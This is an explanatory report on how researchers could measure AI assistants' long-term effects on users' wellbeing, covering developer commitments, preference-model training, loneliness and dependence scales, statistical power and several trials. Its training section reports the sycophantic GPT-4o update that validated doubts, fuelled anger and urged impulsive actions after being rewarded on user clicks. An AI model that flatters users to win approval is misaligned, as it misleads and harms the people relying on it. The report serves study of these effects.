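# Measuring the long-term effects of AI assistants on their users' wellbeing

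## What would it mean for an assistant to serve a user's long-term wellbeing?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, draft text and hold conversations in ordinary language. People use the best-known ones, general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, mostly for practical tasks. Companion chatbots such as Replika are separate products that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies train assistants partly on signs that people liked a response. Some of these companies also say that an assistant should be good for its users in the long run. Researchers can in principle check whether it is, using methods from psychology, medicine and economics. Wellbeing here means how well a person's life is going for them.

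Suppose a man moves to a new city for work in January and knows nobody there. Every evening he talks to a general-purpose assistant for half an hour, about his manager, his sister, or what to cook. He enjoys it and gives nearly every conversation a thumbs-up. By July he has spent about 90 hours talking to it. He may be calmer and sleeping better than he would have been without the assistant, or he may have let the spring go by without meeting anyone. In either case, the company's records could show a satisfied customer who comes back every day.

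### What the developers promise

Anthropic trains Claude using a public description of the character and conduct it wants from the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to attend to users' wellbeing, "giving appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as to immediate interests. Claude should avoid sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's views and choices whether or not this is warranted. It should also avoid fostering "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" where this is not in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection", as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while making clear that other sources of support matter too. Claude should be engaging in the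 way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the "real positive value" and not out of compulsion. This wording dates from January 2026, and Anthropic has said it will keep an up-to-date version on its website.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document had been reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. It paraphrases human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and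 act for themselves.

Long-term wellbeing is not one of the five, but OpenAI's new Model Spec comes close to the subject. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

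Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic also warns readers of a gap between intention and reality. A test would therefore measure the size of a gap that both companies already admit.

OpenAI had earlier been more specific about what it counts as success, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said it watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that returning shows the product is useful. The man in the new city returns daily, so he counts as a success by that measure, and he would count equally if he had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, feeling that he needed it and distressed when he could not reach it.

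### Which of these words could fail a test

Some of this wording could be used directly in a survey. Askell and colleagues want people to leave their conversations "feeling better off" and to feel that Claude has had a "positive impact on their life". A developer can ask users about both, and low scores would be evidence that it had fallen short. The question about impact has a weakness, though, because users must compare their lives with how they would have gone without Claude. To test the model for sycophancy, an investigator can ask it the same question twice, with the user favoring a different answer each time, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. OpenAI's wording on human agency is more testable than it may look, because it refers to an ability, which people can demonstrate without the assistant.

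"Endorse on reflection" is nearly testable, but someone has to decide how much reflection is required and what information it should draw on. If a researcher asks the man in February whether he is happy with his evenings, he will probably say yes, but he might not if he is asked in July and shown the 90-hour figure.

Other phrases can't be tested as they stand. We can't tell whether an assistant gave "appropriate weight" to a user's flourishing, or whether reliance was "excessive", until someone specifies an outcome, a period and the amount of harm that would count as failure. OpenAI defines care in terms of conduct, and good conduct doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A nurse can attend to a patient's circumstances and follow every professional norm while the patient gets worse. OpenAI also set itself "one test" in its 2025 post, asking whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they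 love turned to ChatGPT for support. That is a reasonable question, but the answer would only show how the staff feel.

Promises about conduct are the easier ones to check, and developers and academics already check them. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its desired behaviour in conversations about distress. It also published a benchmark for emotional reliance. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, covers a wider range of behaviours. It used a language model to score 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models against behaviours that experts regard as good or bad for people. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%, with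 the weakest results on users' learning and skills. Human experts agreed with the automated scores in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

Results like these matter because a model that does badly in simulation is unlikely to do well with a real lonely person. But simulated users have no lives to follow in the months after a conversation, so the benchmark can't show whether the behaviours that experts approve of leave real people better off. The answer also depends on what "better off" means.

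### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers mostly defend one of three views about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Each view calls for a different kind of measurement.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. If they are right, researchers should record how users feel, ideally through many short reports at random moments over weeks, because a single question captures only the person's mood at the time and whatever they happen to remember. A thumbs-up after a conversation is also a rough report of feeling, but it covers only the time spent talking to the assistant and leaves out the rest of the user's day.

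Desire theorists think wellbeing depends on whether people get what they want. Many of them count only the wants that would survive informed reflection, since people want many things they wouldn't want if they knew more. The constitution's test for acceptable reliance has the same form. To measure wellbeing in this sense, investigators have to ask people to judge how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, how far they have got with their aims, and whether they would choose the same pattern of use again. It helps to record the aims at the start, because people tend to adjust their goals to fit what happened.

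Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Friendship and competence are on most such lists. An investigator can partly check these from outside, by counting the people someone saw last week or giving them a task to do without help. But somebody has to write the list, and a company that writes one for its users comes close to the paternalism that Anthropic and OpenAI both want to avoid.

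Suppose someone had taken these measurements of the man in the new city. His reported mood has improved since January, mostly in the evenings. He wrote then that he wanted to join a choir and make a couple of friends, but he has done neither. When he sees the 90 hours, he says he would like half of them back. He has also become clearly better at dealing with his manager by rehearsing their conversations with the assistant. The six months went well by a hedonist's standard, but rather badly on the reflective version of the desire theory. The result is mixed on an objective list theory, because he gained competence but made no friends, and the theory has no fixed way to weigh one against the other.

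If he had never wanted company, and still didn't after thinking it over, the desire theorist would have no objection, while the objective-list theorist would have the same one as before. This matters for measurement because psychologists define loneliness as the felt lack of connection, not the absence of company. An assistant could therefore make a man less lonely while leaving him just as alone, and more data can't settle whether that counts as help.

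Askell and colleagues do not choose between the accounts. "Feeling better off" is hedonist language and "endorse on reflection" belongs to the desire theory, while "encouraging genuine connection" and "supporting a person's growth", which they praise, would fit on an objective list. Researchers mostly do not choose either. They measure mood, life satisfaction, mental health, social connection and how well psychological needs, such as the need to feel capable, are met. They report each outcome separately. That seems right while the accounts remain in dispute, but it lets a developer emphasize whichever of the five outcomes looks best afterwards, unless it has said beforehand which results would count as failure.

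Paternalism is less of a concern in measuring users' wellbeing than it first appears. The concern is that an assistant might overrule a user during a conversation, but a company can ask willing users how they are doing six months later without overruling them.

### Why training runs on minutes

Signs of user satisfaction matter for more than marketing, because they also affect how the assistant behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happens. The company starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on good responses written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The qualities OpenAI tries to reward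 include correctness, safety, fit with the Model Spec, and whether users like the answers.

One common way to turn liking into a reward is a preference model. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many thousands of such choices, developers train a second model that gives every response a score, r. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

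P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. The preference model can then score millions of new responses that nobody has read. It has learned to predict choices that took a minute or two, often made by paid raters who would never have to live with the consequences of the advice.

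Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks come from the user who asked, but they are still satisfaction signals, which show only whether someone liked a response at the time. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using an extra reward based on these clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had kept the model from flattering people too much. The new model was noticeably more sycophantic. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had thought it felt slightly off, but users liked it in an A/B test, in which the company gave a small share of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. OpenAI launched the update and began to withdraw it within days.

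Anthropic's published method relies less on users' clicks. Claude generates training material from the constitution, including rankings of possible responses. The test for a response is then closer to whether it fits the stated values than to whether the user liked it, which should help against flattery. But the method doesn't show how users fare over the following months. Ranking responses by their effect on someone's long-term flourishing means forecasting that effect, and the forecasts still need to be checked against what happened.

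Rewarding an assistant directly for how its users are doing six months later would be difficult. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, so the model a user spoke to in January would have been replaced months before his wellbeing was measured in July. It would be even harder to tell which responses helped him. After some 180 conversations, a single wellbeing score can't separate the effects of several thousand responses from each other, or from the effects of his job, his family and the season. The company also doesn't have this score, because it hasn't asked him how he is doing.

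So developers use quick measurements in place of slow ones. Medical researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate measure. For instance, they may measure blood pressure because strokes take years to appear. A surrogate is valid only if changes in it track changes in the slow outcome. To find out whether users' ratings meet that condition, someone has to measure the slow outcome at least once.

### How a study can reach the months

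The obvious method is to compare people who use an assistant a lot with people who don't. If the heavy users are lonelier, the assistant may have made them so, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely, like the man in the new city.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance. If a researcher flips a coin for each of 1,000 volunteers, the two groups will be much alike at the start in loneliness, age and everything that nobody thought to measure. If they differ at the end by more than luck would explain, the difference comes from the condition. A deactivation experiment is a randomised trial in which some existing users of a technology, chosen by chance, give it up for a set time.

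Every trial also needs a comparison condition, which is whatever the other group does, and readers should check it before looking at the result. The man's evenings with the assistant might be better for him than evenings of word games but worse than evenings of texting a friend. A trial that compares two versions of an assistant can show whether a change in the product's behaviour, which the developer controls, helps or harms people, but it cannot show whether they would be better off without the product.

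Trials are expensive and mostly short, so for longer periods researchers use panel studies, which survey the same people several times without assigning them to groups. If a user answers in January, April and July, a researcher can see whether heavier use came before or after a rise in loneliness. The researcher can also compare his answers over time, which removes the influence of anything about him that stays fixed. This comparison doesn't remove the influence of things that change between surveys. A break-up in March could make him both use the assistant more and feel lonelier, and the survey would show use and loneliness rising together even though neither caused the other.

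Studies with any of these designs usually report results in standard deviation (SD) units, which express an effect as a fraction of the typical spread between people. For example, if a loneliness scale from 0 to 100 has an average of 50 and an SD of 20, about two-thirds of people score between 30 and 70. If the assistant group finishes a trial at 52 and the comparison group at 50, the effect is 2 divided by 20, or 0.1 SD. An effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to being lonelier than about 54% of it, and an effect of 0.5 SD would make them lonelier than about 69%. SD units let readers compare studies that use different questionnaires, though the smallest effect a study could detect depends on its size and instruments.

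An average in SD units can also hide how a change is distributed across people. Average loneliness rises by the same 0.1 SD whether everyone in the group becomes 2 points lonelier, which few of them would notice, or nine in ten people do not change and the tenth becomes 20 points lonelier.

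## How is wellbeing measured, and how small a change can a study detect?

Researchers who study AI assistants and wellbeing rely mostly on questionnaires, and many use the same few. The wording of the questions matters because a finding that "chatbot use raises loneliness" may mean only that some people changed their answer from "rarely" to "sometimes".

### Loneliness and company

The usual measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has a 20-item and an 8-item version. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the 8-item version in a four-week trial of ChatGPT. Participants rated statements such as "I lack companionship" and "People are around me but not with me" from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Two statements are positive, such as "I can find companionship when I want it", so researchers reverse those scores before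 averaging. The average score at the start was 2.22, a little above "rarely" (2), with a standard deviation of 0.77. None of the statements contains the word "lonely", which may make them easier to answer for people who would be embarrassed to call themselves lonely.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared Replika with word games and used all 20 items. They scored each item from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 60. The extra items add little, since scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)*.

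Neither version counts how many people someone sees. For that, Fang and colleagues used the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale. It asks how many relatives the person has seen or heard from in the past week, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help, then asks the same about friends. Each answer is scored from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more), and five friends earn the same score as eight. The scale leaves out colleagues and neighbours and doesn't separate a call from a visit, so the man in the new city could score well just by phoning family and old friends. Four of the six questions are about whom a person could turn to, which rarely changes in a month, so someone could give up half their evenings out during a short trial and their score would hardly change.

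### Mood, mental health and psychological needs

The WHO-5 consists of five statements about the past two weeks, such as "My daily life has been filled with things that interest me". People answer from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and researchers multiply the total by 4 to get a score out of 100. A score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing, and the usual threshold for a clinically relevant change is 10 points, as *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction* reports. A systematic review, *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index*, found the questionnaire adequately valid as an outcome in clinical trials. The WHO-5 covers mood and energy but not friendship or purpose. One statement is about waking up rested, so a new parent who is happy but short of sleep could score lower.

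In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used the WHO-5, the UCLA-8 loneliness scale, the Lubben social network scale and a four-item screen for depression and anxiety, the PHQ/GAD-4. The screen asks people how often problems such as "little interest or pleasure in doing things" have bothered them, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Healthy people score close to 0, so the screen can detect them getting worse but not better. Answers to the four questionnaires were so correlated that Kirk and colleagues reduced all 23 items to two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. This reduces noise, but a person who felt lonelier while seeing more friends might show no change in the social score.

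Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, measured wellbeing more broadly. In their trial, some ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks. They used the thriving inventory developed by the psychologists Su, Tay and Diener. Its full version, the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, covers purpose, optimism, mastery and relationships as well as mood. A typical statement is "My life has a clear sense of purpose". This breadth is close to the OECD's recommendation that official surveys measure how people judge their lives, how they feel, and whether they find life meaningful. However, two weeks is a short time for a person's sense of purpose to change.

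Zhao and colleagues also measured three basic psychological needs: autonomy (feeling free to choose), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling close to others). For competence, people rate statements like "I feel confident that I can do things well". Their ratings can't show whether that confidence is justified. Someone who writes every report with an assistant may feel more capable each month while becoming less able to write one alone.

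All these questionnaires depend on memory, but daily experience sampling depends on it less. Participants in the same trial filled in eleven short daily surveys about their emotional state, how many people they had dealt with, and how long they had spent socialising and working. Repetition also reduces noise. If answers from any two days have a correlation of r, the average of k days has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where 1 means no noise. With r = 0.4, a single report has a reliability of 0.4 and the average of eleven has 0.88. But people skip surveys, possibly on their worst days.

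### When does reliance count as a disorder?

Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence with five statements adapted from a scale about dependence on other people. Participants rated statements such as "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness" from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Kirk and colleagues used a single, milder statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which people rated from 0 to 100. Participants could also choose to spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, so the researchers could compare answers with behaviour. The 44% who did so rated their sadness 65.6 on average, compared with 35.9 for the rest. This is decent evidence that the item measures attachment, though very polite people might both say goodbye and report sadness.

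Problematic use is harder to measure fairly. The scale in Fang and colleagues' trial has eleven statements, including "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use of the chatbot" and "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot". Its developers based it on psychiatric criteria for gaming disorder. Spending progressively more time may be a warning sign in a gamer, but a new employee who keeps finding tasks that ChatGPT does well would also agree with that statement. One of the emotional dependence items, about always needing the chatbot to be available, has a similar problem. A blind person who uses an assistant to read letters aloud could agree strongly without being unwell.

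Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that most scales take their criteria wholesale from research on behavioural addiction. One study took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Another counted agreement with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" towards dependence, although agreeing may only show that people find ChatGPT useful. Cut-offs can also be arbitrary. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* sets its "high" category at the top quarter of scores, so about a quarter of its sample would have scored high however little they used AI.

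Some critics reject the idea of chatbot addiction. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes their argument that nobody has shown convincing evidence of impaired control or functional impairment, and that researchers risk treating normal behaviour as an illness. The objection is weaker against some items in the scale that Fang and colleagues used, which cover losing sleep, dropping hobbies and lying to family about chatbot use. People who lose sleep, drop hobbies they used to enjoy or lie to their families have a problem, whether or not we call it addiction. A developer would learn more from those items separately than from the total score.

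Scales for dependence and problematic use can also overlap. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) left out two problematic-use items, one about anxiety when people can't reach the AI and one about failed attempts to cut down, because its dependence scale already covered them. If a study keeps such items in both scales, the scores will correlate partly because the scales share questions.

Most people score near the bottom of the scales for dependence and problematic use. After a week, participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where the minimum is 1. We can learn little from such low averages about the few people who agreed with the statements, so the share who agreed would be more useful.

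### Habits of answering

Asking people directly whether they are lonely is simpler than using a longer scale and good enough for a daily survey, but a single item is a poor basis for judging a product. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Psychometric properties of the short-form UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8) among Chinese adolescents*, gave 3,480 students both the eight-item scale and the single statement "I feel lonely". The correlation was 0.71, so the two measures share about half of their variation.

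The same study shows how wording affects answers. The six negative statements formed one cluster and the two positive ones another. Dropping the positive ones raised the scale's internal consistency (how well its items agree, from 0 to 1) from 0.82 to 0.88. Xu and colleagues suggest that modesty made students reluctant to praise themselves, or that younger students didn't notice that some statements were positive. One of the two, "I am an outgoing person", is also about temperament, which probably doesn't help. But a scale made up only of negative statements can mismeasure people who tend to agree with whatever they read.

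In a randomised trial these habits mostly cancel out, since both groups have them, unless the condition itself changes how people answer. People who have given up AI for two weeks may guess what the researchers hope to find. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this by asking the comparison group to give up AI as well, but only for one day.

Asking people how a chatbot has affected them is even riskier. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their social lives, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day. But how humanlike they found it was not significantly linked to their scores on a separate 18-item scale of social health. Even established scales can give conflicting results, as two loneliness measures did in one year-long panel study.

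### What the questionnaires leave out

Trials of wellbeing rarely test what people can do without the assistant. This is a serious gap because models did worst on users' learning and skills in the ImpactBench simulations. Dagnino and colleagues report converging evidence that people who over-rely on AI for thinking lose skills and perform worse without it. However, most of the studies they reviewed were one-off surveys, and two that examined effects on actual skills reached contrasting results. A trial could provide clearer evidence by having participants do a task without the assistant at the start and again at the end.

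Independent judgement is harder to test. A researcher could ask people to solve an unfamiliar problem, then show them confident but wrong advice from an assistant and count how many who had the right answer keep it.

Studies almost never measure how a person's use of an AI assistant affects other people. Suppose the man in the new city used to ring his sister about his manager and now asks the assistant. His scores might not change, but his sister might miss the calls or be glad of the free evening. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, some participants who gave up AI took their questions to relatives and coworkers instead, but the researchers surveyed only the participants. They could have asked each participant to name two people who would fill in a short survey of their own.

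### How many people a trial needs

A small trial can't reliably detect a small effect, even with a perfect questionnaire. Researchers usually call a difference significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A trial's power is its chance of giving a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size, and most researchers aim for 80%.

Suppose a trial has two groups of n people. Through luck alone, the gap between their averages will vary from one trial to the next, with a typical size of √(2/n) in SD units. This is the standard error. A gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors wide to count as significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect, d, has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the line:

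d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), which gives n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Because d is squared, a trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect half the size.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by measuring everyone's loneliness at the start and adjusting for it, because much of the difference between people's final scores existed before the trial. If the starting score has a correlation of r with the final score, the adjustment multiplies the required number by (1 − r²). Xu and colleagues retested 352 students within four weeks and found a correlation of 0.67. The table gives the number of people needed in each group without adjustment, and with adjustment at correlations of 0.67 and 0.8.

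| Effect (SD) | No adjustment | r = 0.67 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 174 | 96 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 865 | 565 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,461 | 2,261 |

Correlations like these usually weaken as time passes, so a year-long trial would gain less from the adjustment than a month-long one.

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 people to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD. They found that giving up AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD, with a p-value of 0.028, meaning that luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3 times in 100. Those two figures imply a standard error of about 0.045, which repeated surveys and adjustment for other characteristics helped to reduce. The trial therefore had 80% power only for effects of about 0.13 SD or more. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, an identical trial would miss it about four times in ten. Only estimates of about 0.09 SD or more could reach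 significance, so a true effect of 0.05 SD could have done so only if the trial overestimated it. A repeat of the trial is more likely to find a smaller effect than a larger one.

### Reading "no significant effect"

Guingrich and Graziano compared 78 people who chatted with Replika with 77 who played word games and found no significant effect on loneliness. Solving the sample-size formula for effect size shows that groups this large have 80% power only for effects of about 0.45 SD or more. The study would have missed a true effect of 0.1 SD, whether good or bad, about nine times in ten. Its result is therefore compatible with Replika making people slightly lonelier, slightly less lonely, or neither.

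A confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, shows this more clearly than the word "significant". Kirk and colleagues compared versions of a model that invited a personal bond with versions that avoided one. After a month, the difference in users' emotional health was 0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This is also a null result, but it is far more informative because it makes any difference larger than 0.05 SD unlikely. About 730 people finished in each group, and without the adjustment for starting scores the interval would have been roughly ±0.10 SD. However, the study compared only two kinds of chatbot. A developer who wants to rule out a given amount of harm needs a different sample-size calculation from the one above.

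### Dropout and long lists of outcomes

Dropout can undo the balance that random assignment created. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 85.9% of those who gave up AI for two weeks completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the comparison group. If giving up AI had no effect, and the people who left were 0.5 SD less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison group would have lost more of its less lonely members and ended up looking about 0.06 SD lonelier than the group that gave up AI. That is more than half the size of the reported effect. Adjusting for starting scores removes some of this bias, and the researchers got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to allow for dropout. But such corrections work only if the recorded characteristics account for why people left.

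Heavy dropout is a problem even when it is equal across groups. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in Fang and colleagues' trial, 981 finished. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a panel study of Character.AI users, 439 of 1,182 people answered the second survey about a year later. The researchers corrected for the dropout statistically, but they couldn't know how the other 743 people were doing. By contrast, 91% of those who began conversations in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial completed it.

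Testing many outcomes causes a different kind of error, the false positive. If a chatbot has no effect on anything and a researcher tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The usual remedies are to register the main predictions in advance and to apply a stricter standard to the rest. Zhao and colleagues did both. They had registered loneliness as a separate prediction, so they left its p-value of 0.028 uncorrected. If they had grouped it with the other three main outcomes and applied the strictest common correction, they would have multiplied the p-value by four, giving 0.11, which is not significant.

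### Does 0.1 SD matter?

A change of 0.1 SD is very small for one person. In Fang and colleagues' sample, it comes to a total of about 0.6 points across the eight loneliness items. The average would shift that much if six people in ten changed one answer by one step in the same direction and the rest changed none. On the WHO-5, if the SD is 20 points, 0.1 SD is 2 points, a fifth of the change that clinicians consider relevant.

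Among a billion users, a small average increase in loneliness can make millions more people severely lonely. Suppose that loneliness follows a bell curve and that we call the top 10% severely lonely. If everyone becomes 0.1 SD lonelier, the share above that threshold rises to 11.9%, or about 19 million more people. A shift of 0.05 SD would add about 9 million. Most of them would have been close to the threshold already, and no user could tell from their own experience that the assistant was responsible.

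Researchers can also report how many people are affected instead of an average. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a bond-inviting model instead of a bond-avoiding one, one additional person would show a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. This number is easier to picture than a fraction of a standard deviation, but it depends on the cutoff the researchers choose, and the pattern is not a diagnosis.

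Scaling an estimate up to a billion users also scales up its errors. The 19 million figure assumes that the effect is real, lasts, and applies to users unlike the volunteers in a trial. The dropout example produced a false effect of 0.06 SD, which at this scale would add about 11 million nonexistent cases of severe loneliness to the estimate. A developer with a billion users has reason to care about effects of 0.05 SD, but can trust an estimate that small only if the trial is large and nearly everyone finishes it.

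## What happens to people assigned to use a chatbot for several weeks?

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked adults in the United States to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and paid them $100 for finishing. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a "neutral" voice, or speak to an "engaging" voice. The neutral voice was instructed to be formal, composed and efficient, and the engaging voice to be spirited and to reflect the user's emotions.

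Participants were also randomly assigned to one of three kinds of conversation. About a third received a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Another third received a non-personal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest chose their own topics. Combined with the three modes, this made nine groups, all of which used ChatGPT.

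The 981 people in the final analysis talked to ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, or about two and a half hours over the month. The lightest user averaged one minute a day. The heaviest averaged 27.65 minutes, which is less than the man in the new city spends with his assistant every evening.

### What the random assignment changed

Conversation topic and the choice of text or voice clearly affected how long people used the chatbot. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral-voice group 5.56 and the engaging-voice group 6.16, though the researchers had to estimate typing time. People who chose their own topics averaged 6.02 minutes, and those given prompts averaged about 5.

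The effects on wellbeing are less clear. The table shows how final scores differed, in points on each scale, after Fang and colleagues adjusted for earlier scores, age, gender and time spent. They compared the two voices with text, and the two kinds of prompt with free choice of topic.

| | Loneliness (1–4) | Socialising (0–5) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
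| Neutral voice | −0.040 | 0.012 | −0.074 | −0.029 |
| Engaging voice | −0.034 | 0.030 | −0.114 | −0.041 |
| Non-personal prompts | 0.022 | −0.030 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| Personal prompts | 0.032 | −0.012 | −0.058 | −0.030 |
| Each extra SD of daily time | 0.034 | −0.054 | 0.106 | 0.040 |

Fang and colleagues concluded that both voices left people less lonely and less dependent than text did, and that personal conversations left them slightly lonelier but less dependent. Even if these conclusions are right, the effects are small. The largest is the engaging voice's effect on dependence, at about 0.16 standard deviations (SD). The effects on loneliness are about 0.05 SD or less.

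These results are also less certain than the published p-values suggest. The analysis covers 981 people but reports 4,896 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations left after fitting the model. Five rows of data per person, minus nine coefficients, gives exactly that number, so the analysis seems to have counted each person five times. Duplicating their data adds no information but makes the estimates look about √5, or 2.2, times as precise as they are. If we widen the standard errors by that factor, mode and topic have no significant effect on loneliness or socialising. The engaging voice still reduces dependence, and its effect on problematic use is borderline. In a second analysis, which accounted for repeated surveys of the same person, the researchers found no significant effect of mode or topic on any of the four outcomes.

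Adjusting for time spent also undoes some of the randomisation. The engaging voice led people to talk for longer, so comparing an engaging-voice user with a text user who talked for just as long means comparing a fairly typical member of one group with an unusually keen member of the other. They may differ in loneliness for reasons unrelated to the voice. A developer deciding whether to release a voice would learn more from comparing the groups without adjusting for time spent.

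The results on dependence have another weakness. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence and problematic use after a week and used those scores as the baseline, so the baseline included any attachment that formed in the first seven days. If the engaging voice had made people dependent by day five and the novelty then wore off, the voice would appear to have reduced dependence.

The results also leave out 1,558 people who enrolled in the trial. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which reused the trial's data, reports that 644 of them were removed for skipping too many daily tasks and 101 for using the chatbot too little. Someone who stopped the daily conversations because they found them depressing would have been left out of the results.

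### Did talking for longer make people lonelier?

People who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. These links remain significant after the correction for repeated rows. Someone whose daily time was one SD above average finished about 0.04 SD lonelier and 0.15 SD more dependent.

But participants chose whether to talk for 5 minutes or 25, so this is a correlation. Adjusting for loneliness on day one doesn't remove the effect of, say, a break-up in the second week.

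Fang and colleagues also ran the analysis with 47 predictors, including personality, attachment style, earlier chatbot use and opinions of the chatbot. In that version, time spent using the chatbot was no longer significantly linked to loneliness, though it was still linked to less socialising and more dependence. This suggests that the link with loneliness partly reflects who chose to talk for longer. It isn't proof, because some of the opinions, such as trust in the chatbot, may have resulted from using it during the month.

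The randomised groups only weakly test whether heavier use makes people lonelier. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for 1.8 minutes a day more than those assigned text, an increase of about 40%, and did not end up lonelier. But 1.8 minutes a day may be too little to matter even if heavy use is harmful. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign people to talk for, say, 5 or 40 minutes a day, or limit the time of some people who already talk for 40 minutes.

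Loneliness and socialising each fell by about 0.1 SD over the month across all participants. We can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes. Such causes are plausible, because loneliness also fell among people without a chatbot in two other trials, one by De Freitas and one by the makers of the Flourish app.

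### Whom people would rather confide in

The randomly assigned topics had one clearer effect, on whom participants would choose for discussing personal issues. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would choose AI and whether they would choose a human, and they could say yes to both. Shi and colleagues found that the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the group with personal prompts and from 24.9% to 34.4% among people who chose their own topics, but hardly changed in the group with non-personal prompts (20.2% to 19.0%). The share choosing a human fell by about ten percentage points in the personal group and by less than two in the non-personal group.

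All participants used ChatGPT and were randomly assigned personal or non-personal topics, so the difference between the groups is evidence that personal conversations made people more willing to confide in AI. After adjustment for people's initial answers, the odds of choosing AI were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.4).

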